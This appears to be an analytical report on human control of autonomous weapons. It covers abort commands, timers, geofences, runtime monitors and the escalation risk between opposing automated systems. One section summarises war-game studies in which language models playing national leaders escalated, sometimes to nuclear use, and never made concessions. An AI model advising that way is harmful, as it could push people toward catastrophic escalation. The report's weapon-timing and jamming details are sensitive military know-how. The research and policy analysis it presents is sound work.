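By 2026 Ukrainian forces were using small attack drones that can finish an attack after jamming has cut the link to the operator. Jamming and obstacles near the ground often break this link in the last part of the flight. The operator flies the drone by video and marks a target, such as a truck. Software then follows the truck in the camera image and steers the drone towards it.

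This operator decides more than a Phalanx crew does, because the operator has chosen one particular truck. If the drone can attack only that truck, it isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, since the software doesn't select a target. But if the truck passes behind some trees and the software picks up a similar one on the other side, the software has chosen a target that no person has seen. The most important limit to set in advance is therefore that the drone must abandon the attack if it loses the object the operator marked.

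If the drone has 500 m left to fly at 25 m/s, nobody can call it off for the last 20 seconds. An artillery shell can't be called off either, but it lands where the gunner aimed it, while the drone follows the truck. At 50 km/h the truck would cover about 280 m in that time, perhaps into a busy street. If the operator waited until the drone was 200 m away, that period would shrink to 8 seconds and the truck would cover about 110 m. But the jammer might cut the link before the operator had marked anything.

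Boulanin and colleagues conclude that, because an enemy can cut off supervision by jamming, planners have to choose limits that would still be adequate without it. Loitering munitions such as the Harpy need even more care, because no operator selects a particular object to attack. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) notes that people set the flight time, the area and the category of target in advance.

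### How much limits reduce errors

A simple model shows what such limits can achieve. Suppose 200 objects an hour cross a zone, none of them a lawful target, and the software wrongly classes 1% of them as targets. If the weapon attacks everything it classes as a target, then:

Expected wrong attacks = objects per hour × share of the zone × hours × error rate

Over the whole zone for one hour, this gives 200 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 2 expected wrong attacks. Over half the zone for 15 minutes, it gives 200 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.25. If the errors are random and independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack falls from about 86% to 22%.

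A cap of one engagement does not prevent the first mistake, but it prevents a second until someone has looked at what happened. Over the full hour, there would still be an 86% chance of a wrong attack, but never more than one. The cap suits a weapon searching for vehicles much better than a ship's gun, which could stop only one missile in a raid of four.

The model assumes that traffic is steady and that half the zone gets half the traffic. If objects cross in straight lines from all directions, the number entering the zone depends on the length of its boundary, not its area. A square with half the area has 71% of the boundary, so about 141 objects an hour would cross it, and the expected number of wrong attacks in 15 minutes would be 0.35. Limiting the time is therefore more dependable than limiting the area, unless the commander picks the busiest 15 minutes.

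The assumption that errors are independent is more dangerous. Suppose the software's only mistake is that it always takes a certain type of fishing boat for a missile boat. If two of these boats cross the zone in an average hour, the error rate is still 1%. Now suppose 20 of them leave harbour together and pass through the smaller zone during the 15 minutes when the weapon is active. The model predicted 0.25 wrong attacks, but the weapon would attack all 20 boats if it had enough ammunition.

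A weapon capped at one attack would attack one boat. Ten weapons with the same software and the same cap could attack ten, so a commander should also cap the total for the group. After the first attack, someone needs to find out what the weapon hit before allowing any of them to fire again.

Engineers have to establish the 1% error rate through testing. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, they need about 300 trials without an error, because a system with a 1% error rate would pass that many in a row only about 5% of the time. A commander can learn very little from those trials if the test range had no fishing boats.

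### Signing for the decision beforehand

Someone has to choose these limits and answer for them. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders do this in an "advance control directive", which records their decisions for situations where they can't intervene. It is modelled on the documents in which patients say which treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

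In medicine, a directive carries more weight if the patient was well informed and discussed it with experts several times, and Devitt wants directives for weapons to be prepared the same way. A commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and people who know the operation. For a fast weapon, the simulation would run slowly enough for the commander to examine each step. For something like an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks, it would run faster than real time so that people didn't lose concentration.

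The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the legal rules that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would cover safety procedures, recovery of a damaged weapon and the records needed for a later review. Devitt leaves the specific contents to each country and suggests that senior commanders should understand the directives of the units below them and accept ultimate responsibility.

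This would help with a problem in the Patriot and Gettysburg cases, where crews did not know enough about their equipment's faults. It would be hard to sign a properly prepared directive without learning about known faults. The directive would also give investigators a record of what the commander expected. But the proposal is a procedure, and Devitt says it doesn't settle which uses to allow. A commander could follow every step and still approve limits that are far too loose.

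Devitt cites evidence that medical advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because conditions near the end of life change quickly and few conversations cover what happens. But Devitt argues that a machine can be restricted to a small set of functions that people can plan for. This argument works well for a gun that only shoots at missiles, but it gets weaker as the list of permitted missions grows.

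The comparison is also limited because patients accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander's directive mostly puts other people at risk without their consent. Devitt notes that commanders face moral and legal consequences if the weapon does harm. This gives them a reason to be careful but does not replace consent, so the directive has to rest on the law of war, which protects people whether or not they accepted the risk.

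### When circumstances change

Commanders have always had to depart from their plans. Devitt mentions the Battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led the British to disaster. An autonomous weapon can't decide that its instructions no longer make sense, so a person has to foresee how circumstances might change or be able to intervene.

International humanitarian law also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. This precaution comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

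Boulanin and colleagues argue that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when someone activates it, because anything in the area that fits the target description is in danger from then on. Others hold that it begins only when the weapon detects or selects a target. If the attack begins at activation, it is already under way when civilians walk into the area an hour later, and the duty to suspend it applies.

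Nothing "becomes apparent" to a commander who isn't watching, but the other precautions, such as choosing means that limit civilian harm, still apply before the attack starts. A commander who sends an unsupervised weapon into a place where people come and go, when a supervised one was available, has probably failed to take those precautions. The commander can comply by watching the weapon and being able to stop it, or by setting limits so tight that a relevant change is very unlikely while the weapon is active.

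How tight time limits need to be depends on the place. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive at a village crossroads at random, six an hour on average. The chance that none arrives is about 90% over one minute, 22% over 15 minutes and one in 400 over an hour. In a stretch of sea where a civilian vessel ignores the warnings once every ten hours on average, the chance that none does so over 15 minutes is 97.5%. A 15-minute limit would therefore usually avoid civilian vessels at sea, but a civilian vehicle would usually arrive at the crossroads within that time.

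Surrender is harder to plan for than arrivals. A soldier can become protected within a second by surrendering or being badly wounded, without moving or changing clothes. Designers could program a weapon to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but people also surrender by dropping a rifle, raising their hands or shouting. Boulanin and colleagues add that a soldier may choose to spare someone the law allows them to shoot, and a weapon that fires whenever its sensors register a match removes that choice.

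Experts disagree about whether better technology could solve these problems. Some think more capable software would reduce the control users need during an attack. Others think the law requires people to make the judgements themselves, however good the software is. Both groups accept the three kinds of control as a minimum for now, so they can agree on what a commander should do today.

### Open sea and towns

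Autonomous targeting began mostly at sea and in the air. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a paper by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, notes that these settings are generally less complex. An incoming missile is a military object by nature, remains one until it arrives, and can't surrender. Few other things over open water fly like a missile, and a navy can warn most of them away. The crew can therefore describe the target in a few measurements and rely on that description as long as the surroundings stay the same. US policy makes an exception for defences against such time-critical attacks.

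In a town, whether a person or building is a lawful target depends on what the person is doing or who is using the building. A house stops being a military objective when the fighters leave, though it looks the same to a sensor. A commander usually can't keep residents out, and limiting how long the weapon is active or the area it operates in helps only until someone else enters that area. For weapons aimed at people, Boulanin and colleagues conclude that limits on the weapon and its environment are unlikely to be enough, and that a person will probably have to supervise or approve each use of force.

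That brings back the delay that advance limits were supposed to avoid, but there is often time for it. A person on foot covers about 15 m in ten seconds, while a supersonic missile covers more than 8 km in the same time. An attacker who needs another minute to see whether someone is armed will often have it, although a soldier already under fire may not.

A tank with an active protection system in a crowded street needs both kinds of control. A description based on speed and trajectory can still identify an incoming grenade, because grenades fly the same way in a town as elsewhere. But the description does not protect a family standing beside the tank, and nobody can check for bystanders once the grenade is in the air. The crew has to decide before driving into the street whether to leave the system on.

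## Can a weapon be made to stop safely?

Most limits set in advance need a device inside the weapon that stops it when its time runs out, it leaves its area or it loses contact with its operator. Engineers have built such devices for more than a century, and treaties have long required some of them, so we can check how well they have worked.

### Mines and torpedoes

A sea mine that explodes on contact will do so whether it is hit by a warship or a trawler. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also requires anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed.

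The convention applies only if every country in the war has joined it. It also let countries without suitable mines convert their old ones "as soon as possible". According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal study, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, though it has influenced customary law.

In 1996 states amended a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty, to limit how often land mines may fail to disable themselves. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996) sets these limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

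The 120-day limit relies on a back-up called self-deactivation, in which an essential part such as a battery permanently runs out. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines and the back-up independently fails in 1%, one mine in 1,000 would still work. An army that scattered 10,000 mines could therefore leave 1,000 unexploded after a month, and ten still working after four months, without breaking the rule. Anti-personnel mines laid by hand must meet the same standard unless soldiers fence and monitor the area. For scattered anti-vehicle mines, the protocol sets no percentages and requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

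### How the devices performed

US forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War. The Defense Department said that 99.99% of such mines destroy themselves as intended, which would have left about 12. But GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, cites the records of a contractor that reported finding 1,977 such mines in the one sector it cleared, out of seven in Kuwait.

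The Department of Defense objected that the report contained factual inaccuracies. The contractor's data have at least one problem, because they include 746 artillery-fired anti-tank mines when the military reported firing only 432. But even without those 746, the count is 1,231, about a hundred times the expected number.

The department's confidence came from tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground, which left no live mines behind. That many tests can rule out a failure rate much above one in 22,000 under the same conditions. But Army manuals warned that the mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces, and in the Gulf the wind kept burying them. The Army's 1998 manual also said that 2% to 5% of the mines fail to self-destruct as intended. At that rate, 2,400 to 5,900 out of 118,000 would fail.

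The 1,977 mines the contractor found are about 1.7% of those used. Even if several times as many lay elsewhere, the total could have been within the 10% limit that states adopted five years later. Their batteries should have died within 120 days, so it is less clear whether they still worked as mines. A mine with a flat battery can't detect anyone, but it still contains explosive. The contractor's staff told GAO that more than a year after the war they had seen what they thought were dud mines explode with no apparent trigger, and that they suspected the desert heat.

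Cluster munitions have a similar record. In *M85*, King, Dullum and Østern (2007) studied a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism that Israel had used in Lebanon. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the study, says the failure rate in combat was probably around 10%, higher than expected. It adds in *Notice of Re-Release* that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make duds more unpredictable for the people who clear them. It also calculates that a 1% failure rate would still have left roughly 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war.

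The issue came up again in March 2026, when Iranian state media showed what experts identified as American Gator anti-tank mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and CENTCOM declined to comment. The War Zone's *Is the U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines to Stop Iranian Missile Launchers* (2026) reports that users can set these mines to self-destruct after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, but that the mines sometimes fail to do so. Human Rights Watch's *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026) asked the Pentagon whether it had used the mines and what it does about mines that fail.

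### Seven ways to stop a weapon

Autonomous weapons can use the same devices as mines, along with several that need a radio, a navigation system or a second computer.

| Mechanism | Trigger | Action | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator abort | A person sends a command | The weapon breaks off its attack | Jamming blocks the command, or it arrives too late |
| Timer | A preset period ends | The weapon holds fire, lands or destroys itself | The clock breaks, or the harm happens earlier |
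| Self-destruct | A timer, a command or a fault | An explosion | It doesn't go off, or it injures people nearby |
| Self-deactivation | A battery or other part runs out | The weapon can no longer work | It takes days or months and leaves explosive behind |
| Geofence | The weapon reaches a preset boundary | It turns back or stops | False navigation signals, or too little room to turn |
| Lost-link behaviour | No signal for a set time | It holds fire, returns, lands or carries on | A brief dropout triggers it, or an enemy does so deliberately |
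| Independent monitor | Measurements break a safety rule | It overrides the main software | The measurements are wrong, or the rule omits the danger |

A fail-safe design puts a weapon into its least harmful state when something goes wrong. Self-deactivation comes close, because a battery runs down even if every other part fails. US scatterable mines also test their own circuits as they arm, and the roughly 0.5% that fail the test blow up immediately. Exploding is sensible for mines that have just landed in an empty field, but it would be a bad response to a fault in a drone above a market.

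States have been discussing similar requirements for autonomous weapons. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts that meets under the CCW, includes a measure under which states should ensure that these weapons can be deactivated in time "and/or" have self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms. (Self-neutralisation makes a weapon inoperable without destroying it.) A state could therefore choose a timer without an abort command, or an abort command without a timer. The draft is also weaker than the 1996 rules on mines in that it sets no maximum failure rate.

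### Rockets that destroy themselves

A rocket that veers off course can reach a town within seconds. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground tracked the rocket and sent a destruct command if it became dangerous. SpaceX first automated this decision on board a Falcon 9 launched on 19 February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* (2017).

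Simpson's *Autonomous Flight Safety System* describes the NASA design. A box on the rocket has its own processors and takes position data from several satellite and inertial sensors. Engineers keep it as independent of the rocket's other systems as they can, so that a fault in the guidance system won't disable it too. Before launch, safety officials load it with rules for that flight. One rule checks whether the rocket, or the place where it would land if its engines stopped now, has crossed a boundary. Others check whether a measurement such as speed has passed a limit, or whether the rocket has gone through a "gate" on its planned path.

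The "green-time" rule applies when tracking data are lost. Suppose the predicted landing point is 60 km inside the boundary and could move towards it at no more than 3 km/s. The rocket can then fly for 20 seconds without data before it could endanger anyone outside. If the data return within that time, the flight continues.

The system waits because destroying a healthy rocket is expensive, and a rocket well inside the boundary threatens nobody outside it. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Termination System* estimates that removing the safety officer saves 3 to 5 seconds. At 3 km/s the landing point moves 9 to 15 km in that time, so officials can let the rocket get that much closer to the boundary before it must destroy itself. In this case, removing the officer makes the safeguard faster and less likely to destroy a rocket needlessly.

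The same presentation sets a reliability target of 99.9% with 95% confidence. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure. Engineers can also run the system in "shadow mode", in which it makes decisions during a real launch but can't act on them. Rocket Lab, a launch company, had done this on four flights by 2019.

Early flight tests found problems with the sensors. In 2006, two satellite receivers lost their signal when the rocket ignited and never recovered it. In 2007, engineers drew a forbidden zone across the normal path of a Falcon 1. Both processors correctly issued a destruct command when the rocket's predicted landing point entered the zone and withdrew the command when it left. But bad position data caused one processor to register first-stage burnout too early.

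Rocket Lab's first launch, in May 2017, shows how a stop rule can fail when nothing is wrong with the vehicle. Four minutes after lift-off, ground equipment lost contact with a rocket that was on course for orbit. Safety officials followed their procedure and ended the flight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017). Someone had misconfigured the equipment, and the company told SpaceNews that the cause was in essence "an incorrect tick box". An automatic system with the same rule and the same missing data would also have ended the flight.

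SpaceX's Starship had the opposite problem in April 2023. Its safety software issued the destruct command and all the detonators fired, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", Aerospace America reports. The explosives were too weak to destroy it promptly, and Elon Musk said it needed a much longer explosive cord.

### An aircraft that pulls itself up

Pilots of fast jets sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. The US Air Force began fitting F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in September 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. Just before it would be too late to avoid the ground by rolling upright and pulling up hard, the system performs that manoeuvre.

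Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s. If it pulls up at 5 g, its path curves with a radius of about 1.6 km and it loses about 210 m of height before levelling out. If it first takes one second to roll upright, it loses another 125 m. The system could therefore wait until the aircraft was about 340 m above flat ground, plus a safety margin. A pilot who took two seconds to respond to a warning would need 250 m more.

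The system takes over only when a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so, so it rarely gets in the way. Pilots often dive towards the ground or fly low on purpose. If the system took over whenever they came close, it would ruin those manoeuvres and they would want to switch it off. Defence Blog reports that it needs no action from the pilot but has an override.

In 2016, a foreign student training in Arizona blacked out in a high-g turn, and his F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system recovered the aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 deaths and that the system can prevent 98% of these. The 98% is an estimate, and the count of saves can't confirm it because it leaves out any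 crashes the system failed to prevent.

### Overriding a learned controller

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to software. Engineers often can't prove that a neural network trained to fly a drone will behave well in every situation, but they can still let it fly if a simple monitor checks it and a simple back-up controller can take over. Many times a second, the monitor checks whether the back-up could keep the drone safe if it took over at that moment. If the back-up is about to lose that ability, it takes control.

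Take a drone that must stay inside a geofence. Its stopping distance is:

Distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking)

At 25 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the drone needs 65 m to stop. The network can control it without restriction until it is 65 m from the fence and heading straight for it. If a person had to intervene, and took two seconds to notice the problem and press a button, the limit would have to be about 113 m.

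Engineers don't need to understand the network for this to work, but they do need accurate measurements, a working back-up and a correct rule. If the monitor relies on a false satellite signal, it will keep the drone inside a fence that is in the wrong place. The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back, because a network that regains control too early may steer the drone straight back towards the fence. A network that always trains with the monitor switched on may also learn to rely on it for braking.

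Monitors of this type could enforce many of the limits set on a weapon in advance, including where it operates, how long it runs and how many shots it fires. They could also block attacks on a list of known hospitals and schools. For example, a separate computer set to cut power to the trigger after one shot will do so even if the targeting software has found ten more targets.

### Why there is no such rule for civilians

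The rules for rockets and F-16s use quantities that instruments can measure, such as position, speed and height. But no instrument measures whether a person is a lawful target, which depends on who they are and what they are doing.

A simple rule is safe only if everything that meets it deserves the same response. Even a precise physical rule can pick out the wrong things, as when the Tornado met the Patriot's criteria for a missile.

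Engineers could train a second network to recognise civilians and veto the first. Suppose the targeting software wrongly selects 1% of the civilian vehicles it sees, and the second network recognises 90% of civilian vehicles. If the two networks' mistakes were unrelated, the second would catch 90% of the first's, and the error rate would fall to 0.1%. But if both learned from similar photographs, they might both mistake a truck carrying pipes for a rocket launcher, and the second would catch far fewer than 90%. A ground-collision system avoids this problem because it doesn't need to recognise anything that the pilot might also get wrong.

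### Abort commands and lost links

An abort command lets a person stop an attack for reasons that no monitor can measure, but it has to arrive in time. Suppose an operator watches through a geostationary satellite link as a munition dives at 100 m/s. The link adds nearly half a second, and the operator needs at least a second to recognise a child and react. The munition travels about 150 m before the command arrives, and it then needs time to steer away. If the child appears when the munition is less than 150 m away, the command arrives too late.

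An enemy can also jam the abort command. If the weapon accepts any abort signal, the enemy can disarm it by sending a fake one. Requiring a secret code prevents this, but the weapon may then reject a genuine command that arrives garbled.

One remedy is to make the weapon stop when it loses its link, after a delay chosen by the designer. Suppose the link drops six times an hour and the dropouts last one second on average, with short ones much more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). A weapon that stops after one second without a signal will stop needlessly about twice an hour. One that waits five seconds will do so about once every 25 hours, but at 25 m/s it will fly 125 m before it reacts.

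Making weapons stop when they lose their link also gives the enemy an easy defence, because a jammer can then turn away every weapon that comes near. This is why Ukrainian forces wanted drones that could continue without a link. Commanders will want a drone to give up when its link fails if they worry more about a wrong attack than about jamming, and to continue otherwise.

Large groups are harder to stop than single weapons. If each of 100 drones has a 99% chance of receiving an abort command, the chance that all of them will stop is only 37%, and on average one will carry on. Sending the command three times would almost solve this if failures were independent, but a hill or a jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the other two. If the drones share out targets among themselves, those that missed the command may also take over the targets of those that stopped.

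An onboard timer can stop a weapon without a communications link, but a group of weapons with timers won't necessarily all stop at once. US scatterable mines self-destruct after 80% to 100% of their set time, so mines set for four hours should go off at different times over the last 48 minutes. A drone swarm could use more accurate clocks, but a software error in the timer might affect every drone.

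### When stopping is dangerous

The least harmful state depends on who needs protection. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that designers of uncrewed rockets worry most about a rocket that should be destroyed and isn't, and therefore many serious faults in the safety system trigger destruction. With astronauts on board, a single fault must not destroy the rocket, and the system may have to delay the explosion while they escape.

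Shutting down an air defence weapon can endanger the people it defends. If a monitor stops a ship's gun because the system that identifies friendly aircraft has failed, the shutdown protects those aircraft but leaves the crew more exposed to attack.

No single default is right, as a rough count of lives shows. Suppose a missile that gets through kills 37 people, as on the USS Stark, and a mistaken shot kills the two people in a fighter jet. If the gun always hits, firing leads to fewer deaths on average when the chance that the contact is a missile is above about 5% (2/39). If the contact might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, the chance has to be above about 89% (290/327). In the earlier Patriot example, nine of the 13 alarms (about 69%) were real missiles. That would favour firing if the false alarms were all fighters and holding fire if they were all airliners. The law also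 requires the crew to do everything feasible to check what the contact is.

A navy can make the choice less stark by planning for partial stops. When a fault appears, the gun could switch from automatic to manual, or hold fire only in the direction of an air corridor. Another ship could also take over before the gun shuts down, but that takes minutes to arrange, so a monitor that detects a fault when a missile is 20 seconds away shouldn't simply switch the gun off. The crew must decide beforehand what the monitor should do, and the answer may differ between empty ocean and a strait with airliners overhead.

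## Could automated forces on both sides escalate before anyone steps in?

Two opposing automated weapons can start a fight that neither government wanted, even when both work as designed, because each one's response can set off the other's. A timer or an abort command can stop a weapon that has run too long or selected the wrong target, but these safeguards don't help much against this kind of escalation.

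### Two drone patrols

Suppose two countries, Blue and Red, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. Blue's drones turn towards any aircraft that comes within 10 km and track it by radar. Red's drones treat radar tracking as preparation for an attack, so they jam it. Drones on both sides are allowed to fire in self-defence at an aircraft within 3 km that has tracked or jammed them. One day a faulty navigation unit takes a Red drone off course.

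1. At 0 seconds, the Red drone comes within 10 km of a Blue one.
2. At 1 second, the Blue drone turns towards it and starts tracking.
3. At 3 seconds, the Red drone jams the radar and turns to face the threat.
4. At 5 seconds, Blue's software classes the jamming as hostile and calls in two more drones. Red's software detects them and calls in four.
5. At about 35 seconds, the first two drones, closing at 200 m/s, are 3 km apart, and one of them fires.

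A military lawyer could reasonably approve each of these rules on its own. If Blue's officers get an alert at 5 seconds, they have half a minute to work out that the Red drone is lost, and Red's officers have to reach a similar conclusion about Blue. Afterwards, Blue's records will start with an intrusion and Red's with a radar lock, so each government can honestly blame the other.

If Blue sends *a* drones for every Red drone it detects, and Red sends *b* for every Blue one, each full round of two steps multiplies the force by *a* × *b*. The build-up grows if this product is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. With 1.5 on both sides, one drone leads to a response of more than 11 after six steps (1.5⁶ ≈ 11.4). At five seconds a step, that takes 30 seconds. If officers spent ten minutes on each step, it would take an hour, and someone would probably step in.

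Neither government can find the product of the two ratios by testing its own drones, because it knows only its own ratio. Blue's ratio of 1.2 and Red's of 0.9 both look moderate, but their product is 1.08, so the build-up grows. One side can stop the growth alone. If Blue cuts its ratio to 1, the product falls to 0.9, though Blue's commanders may have to accept being outnumbered for a while.

### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

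The best-documented loop of this kind was the May 6 flash crash on American financial markets. According to Euromoney's *Securities trading*, investigators traced the crash to a mutual fund's program for selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

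High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first nine minutes of selling. Then they started selling too, which raised the trading volume and made the fund's program sell faster. If volume is 30,000 contracts a minute, the program sells 2,700 in the next minute. If the high-frequency traders double the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program sells 5,400, even though no new buyer has appeared. The regulators found in their final report that these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings.

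At 2.45 pm and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price stabilised and began to recover, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause therefore broke the loop, but the fund's program that had fed it kept selling until 2.51. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45, so it sold most of its order after the pause, into a rising market.

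*SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348. Euromoney found that some people in the business doubted the official explanation, and a British trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted manipulating the same market with orders he meant to cancel. The trigger for the crash is therefore less certain than the way the programs reinforced each other.

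The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, were not triggered that day, according to the official findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*. Within weeks, the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, was working with exchanges on trading pauses for individual shares. At first, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began blocking trades outside a band around the recent average price, and regulators lowered the thresholds for halting the whole market to falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020.

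### What carries over to war

A stock exchange sees every order placed on it and can halt all trading at once, and its members have agreed in advance to obey. After the 2010 crash, exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No institution can monitor and halt two opposing armed forces in this way, and deaths can't be reversed as trades can.

Armed forces can still copy the pauses that trading firms set for themselves. A navy could program its drones to call in no more than two reinforcements in ten minutes, whatever the other side does. In the 2010 flash crash, such pauses protected many firms but removed buyers from a falling market. A navy that holds back its drones risks leaving a similar gap if its opponent keeps advancing, so it may need other defences.

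The five-second pause also worked because some investors thought the shares were worth more than the falling price and needed only a moment to start buying. An advisory committee still worried that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Officers watching the strait would need minutes, and would have to use that time to find out what had happened. If both sides instead used a five-minute pause to bring up more aircraft, the fighting would resume on a larger scale.

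### Language models in war games

Armed forces also want AI to advise commanders on slower decisions, such as how to respond to an opponent's move. To study how such advice might escalate a conflict, researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of rival countries.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight copies of the same model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, even when the game began without any conflict. They built up arms in response to each other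 and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. The researchers warned that their instructions to the models probably affected the results, and all five models are now several generations old.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could be different, from a list running from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Counting both sides when a model played a copy of itself, each model played 14 sides. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

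| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through accidents built into the game. To imitate technical failures and unauthorised actions, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one and told only that model. In both cases GPT-5.2 had already chosen a severe step, which the game raised to the maximum. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. The opponent could see the action but not whether it was intended, much like Blue's officers watching the lost Red drone.

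After a nuclear threat or attack, the opposing model de-escalated only 25% of the time. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Even when Claude played against a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

Deadlines appeared to change GPT-5.2's behaviour greatly. Of the six sides it played without a deadline, one used tactical nuclear weapons. All eight sides it played with a deadline did so. If deadlines made no difference and the sides were independent, a split this lopsided would occur about three times in 1,000. But, as Payne acknowledges, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may account for some of the change. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would help to separate the two effects.

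These experiments are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear attack in a real crisis. Nobody's life depended on the outcome, every game produced a winner, and Payne's instructions made one of the leaders inclined to take risks. The format may also encourage escalation. Rivera and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavily computerised war games were more likely to end in nuclear use. Payne's study had no human players for comparison. Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, but that study used older models.

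Buyers of such a system can learn more from the change in GPT-5.2. A staff that tested it only in crises without deadlines would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious, and then relied on it under deadlines, when it behaved worst. Developers have since released newer models, which would need the same test.

### When the warning is nuclear

A long-range nuclear missile takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow when the satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but his report would inform the people who had that authority.

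Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov later said he had been far from certain.

Some officials and analysts now propose using AI to analyse the warning data, hoping that it will make fewer mistakes and leave leaders more time to decide. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that it will save time. They argue that people have to check each warning, because even very accurate software can make a rare mistake, which could start a nuclear war. The software may also make errors that no person would make, and it may be unable to explain its conclusion. If it saves two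 minutes of analysis but adds four minutes of checking, leaders have two minutes less to decide.

Alarms have to be checked because real attacks are so rare that even a reliable system's alarms would often be false. Suppose a real attack came once a century on average, and the system detected every attack but also gave one false alarm a decade. Only one alarm in 11 would be real. If engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, half the alarms would still be false.

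Amoroso and colleagues' argument has a gap, because officers also have to check warnings from the existing systems. AI leaves leaders less time only if its warnings take longer to check than the ones they get now. That seems likely for software that gives a verdict and a confidence score, but less likely for software that quickly finds the relevant few seconds of satellite footage and shows them to an officer.

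But faster software can't eliminate all of the delay. Petrov's best independent check was ground radar, which can't detect a missile until it has climbed above the radar's horizon, minutes after launch. Leaders would gain more time from a policy that didn't require them to retaliate before the missiles land, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, recommends moving away from plans for prompt retaliation.

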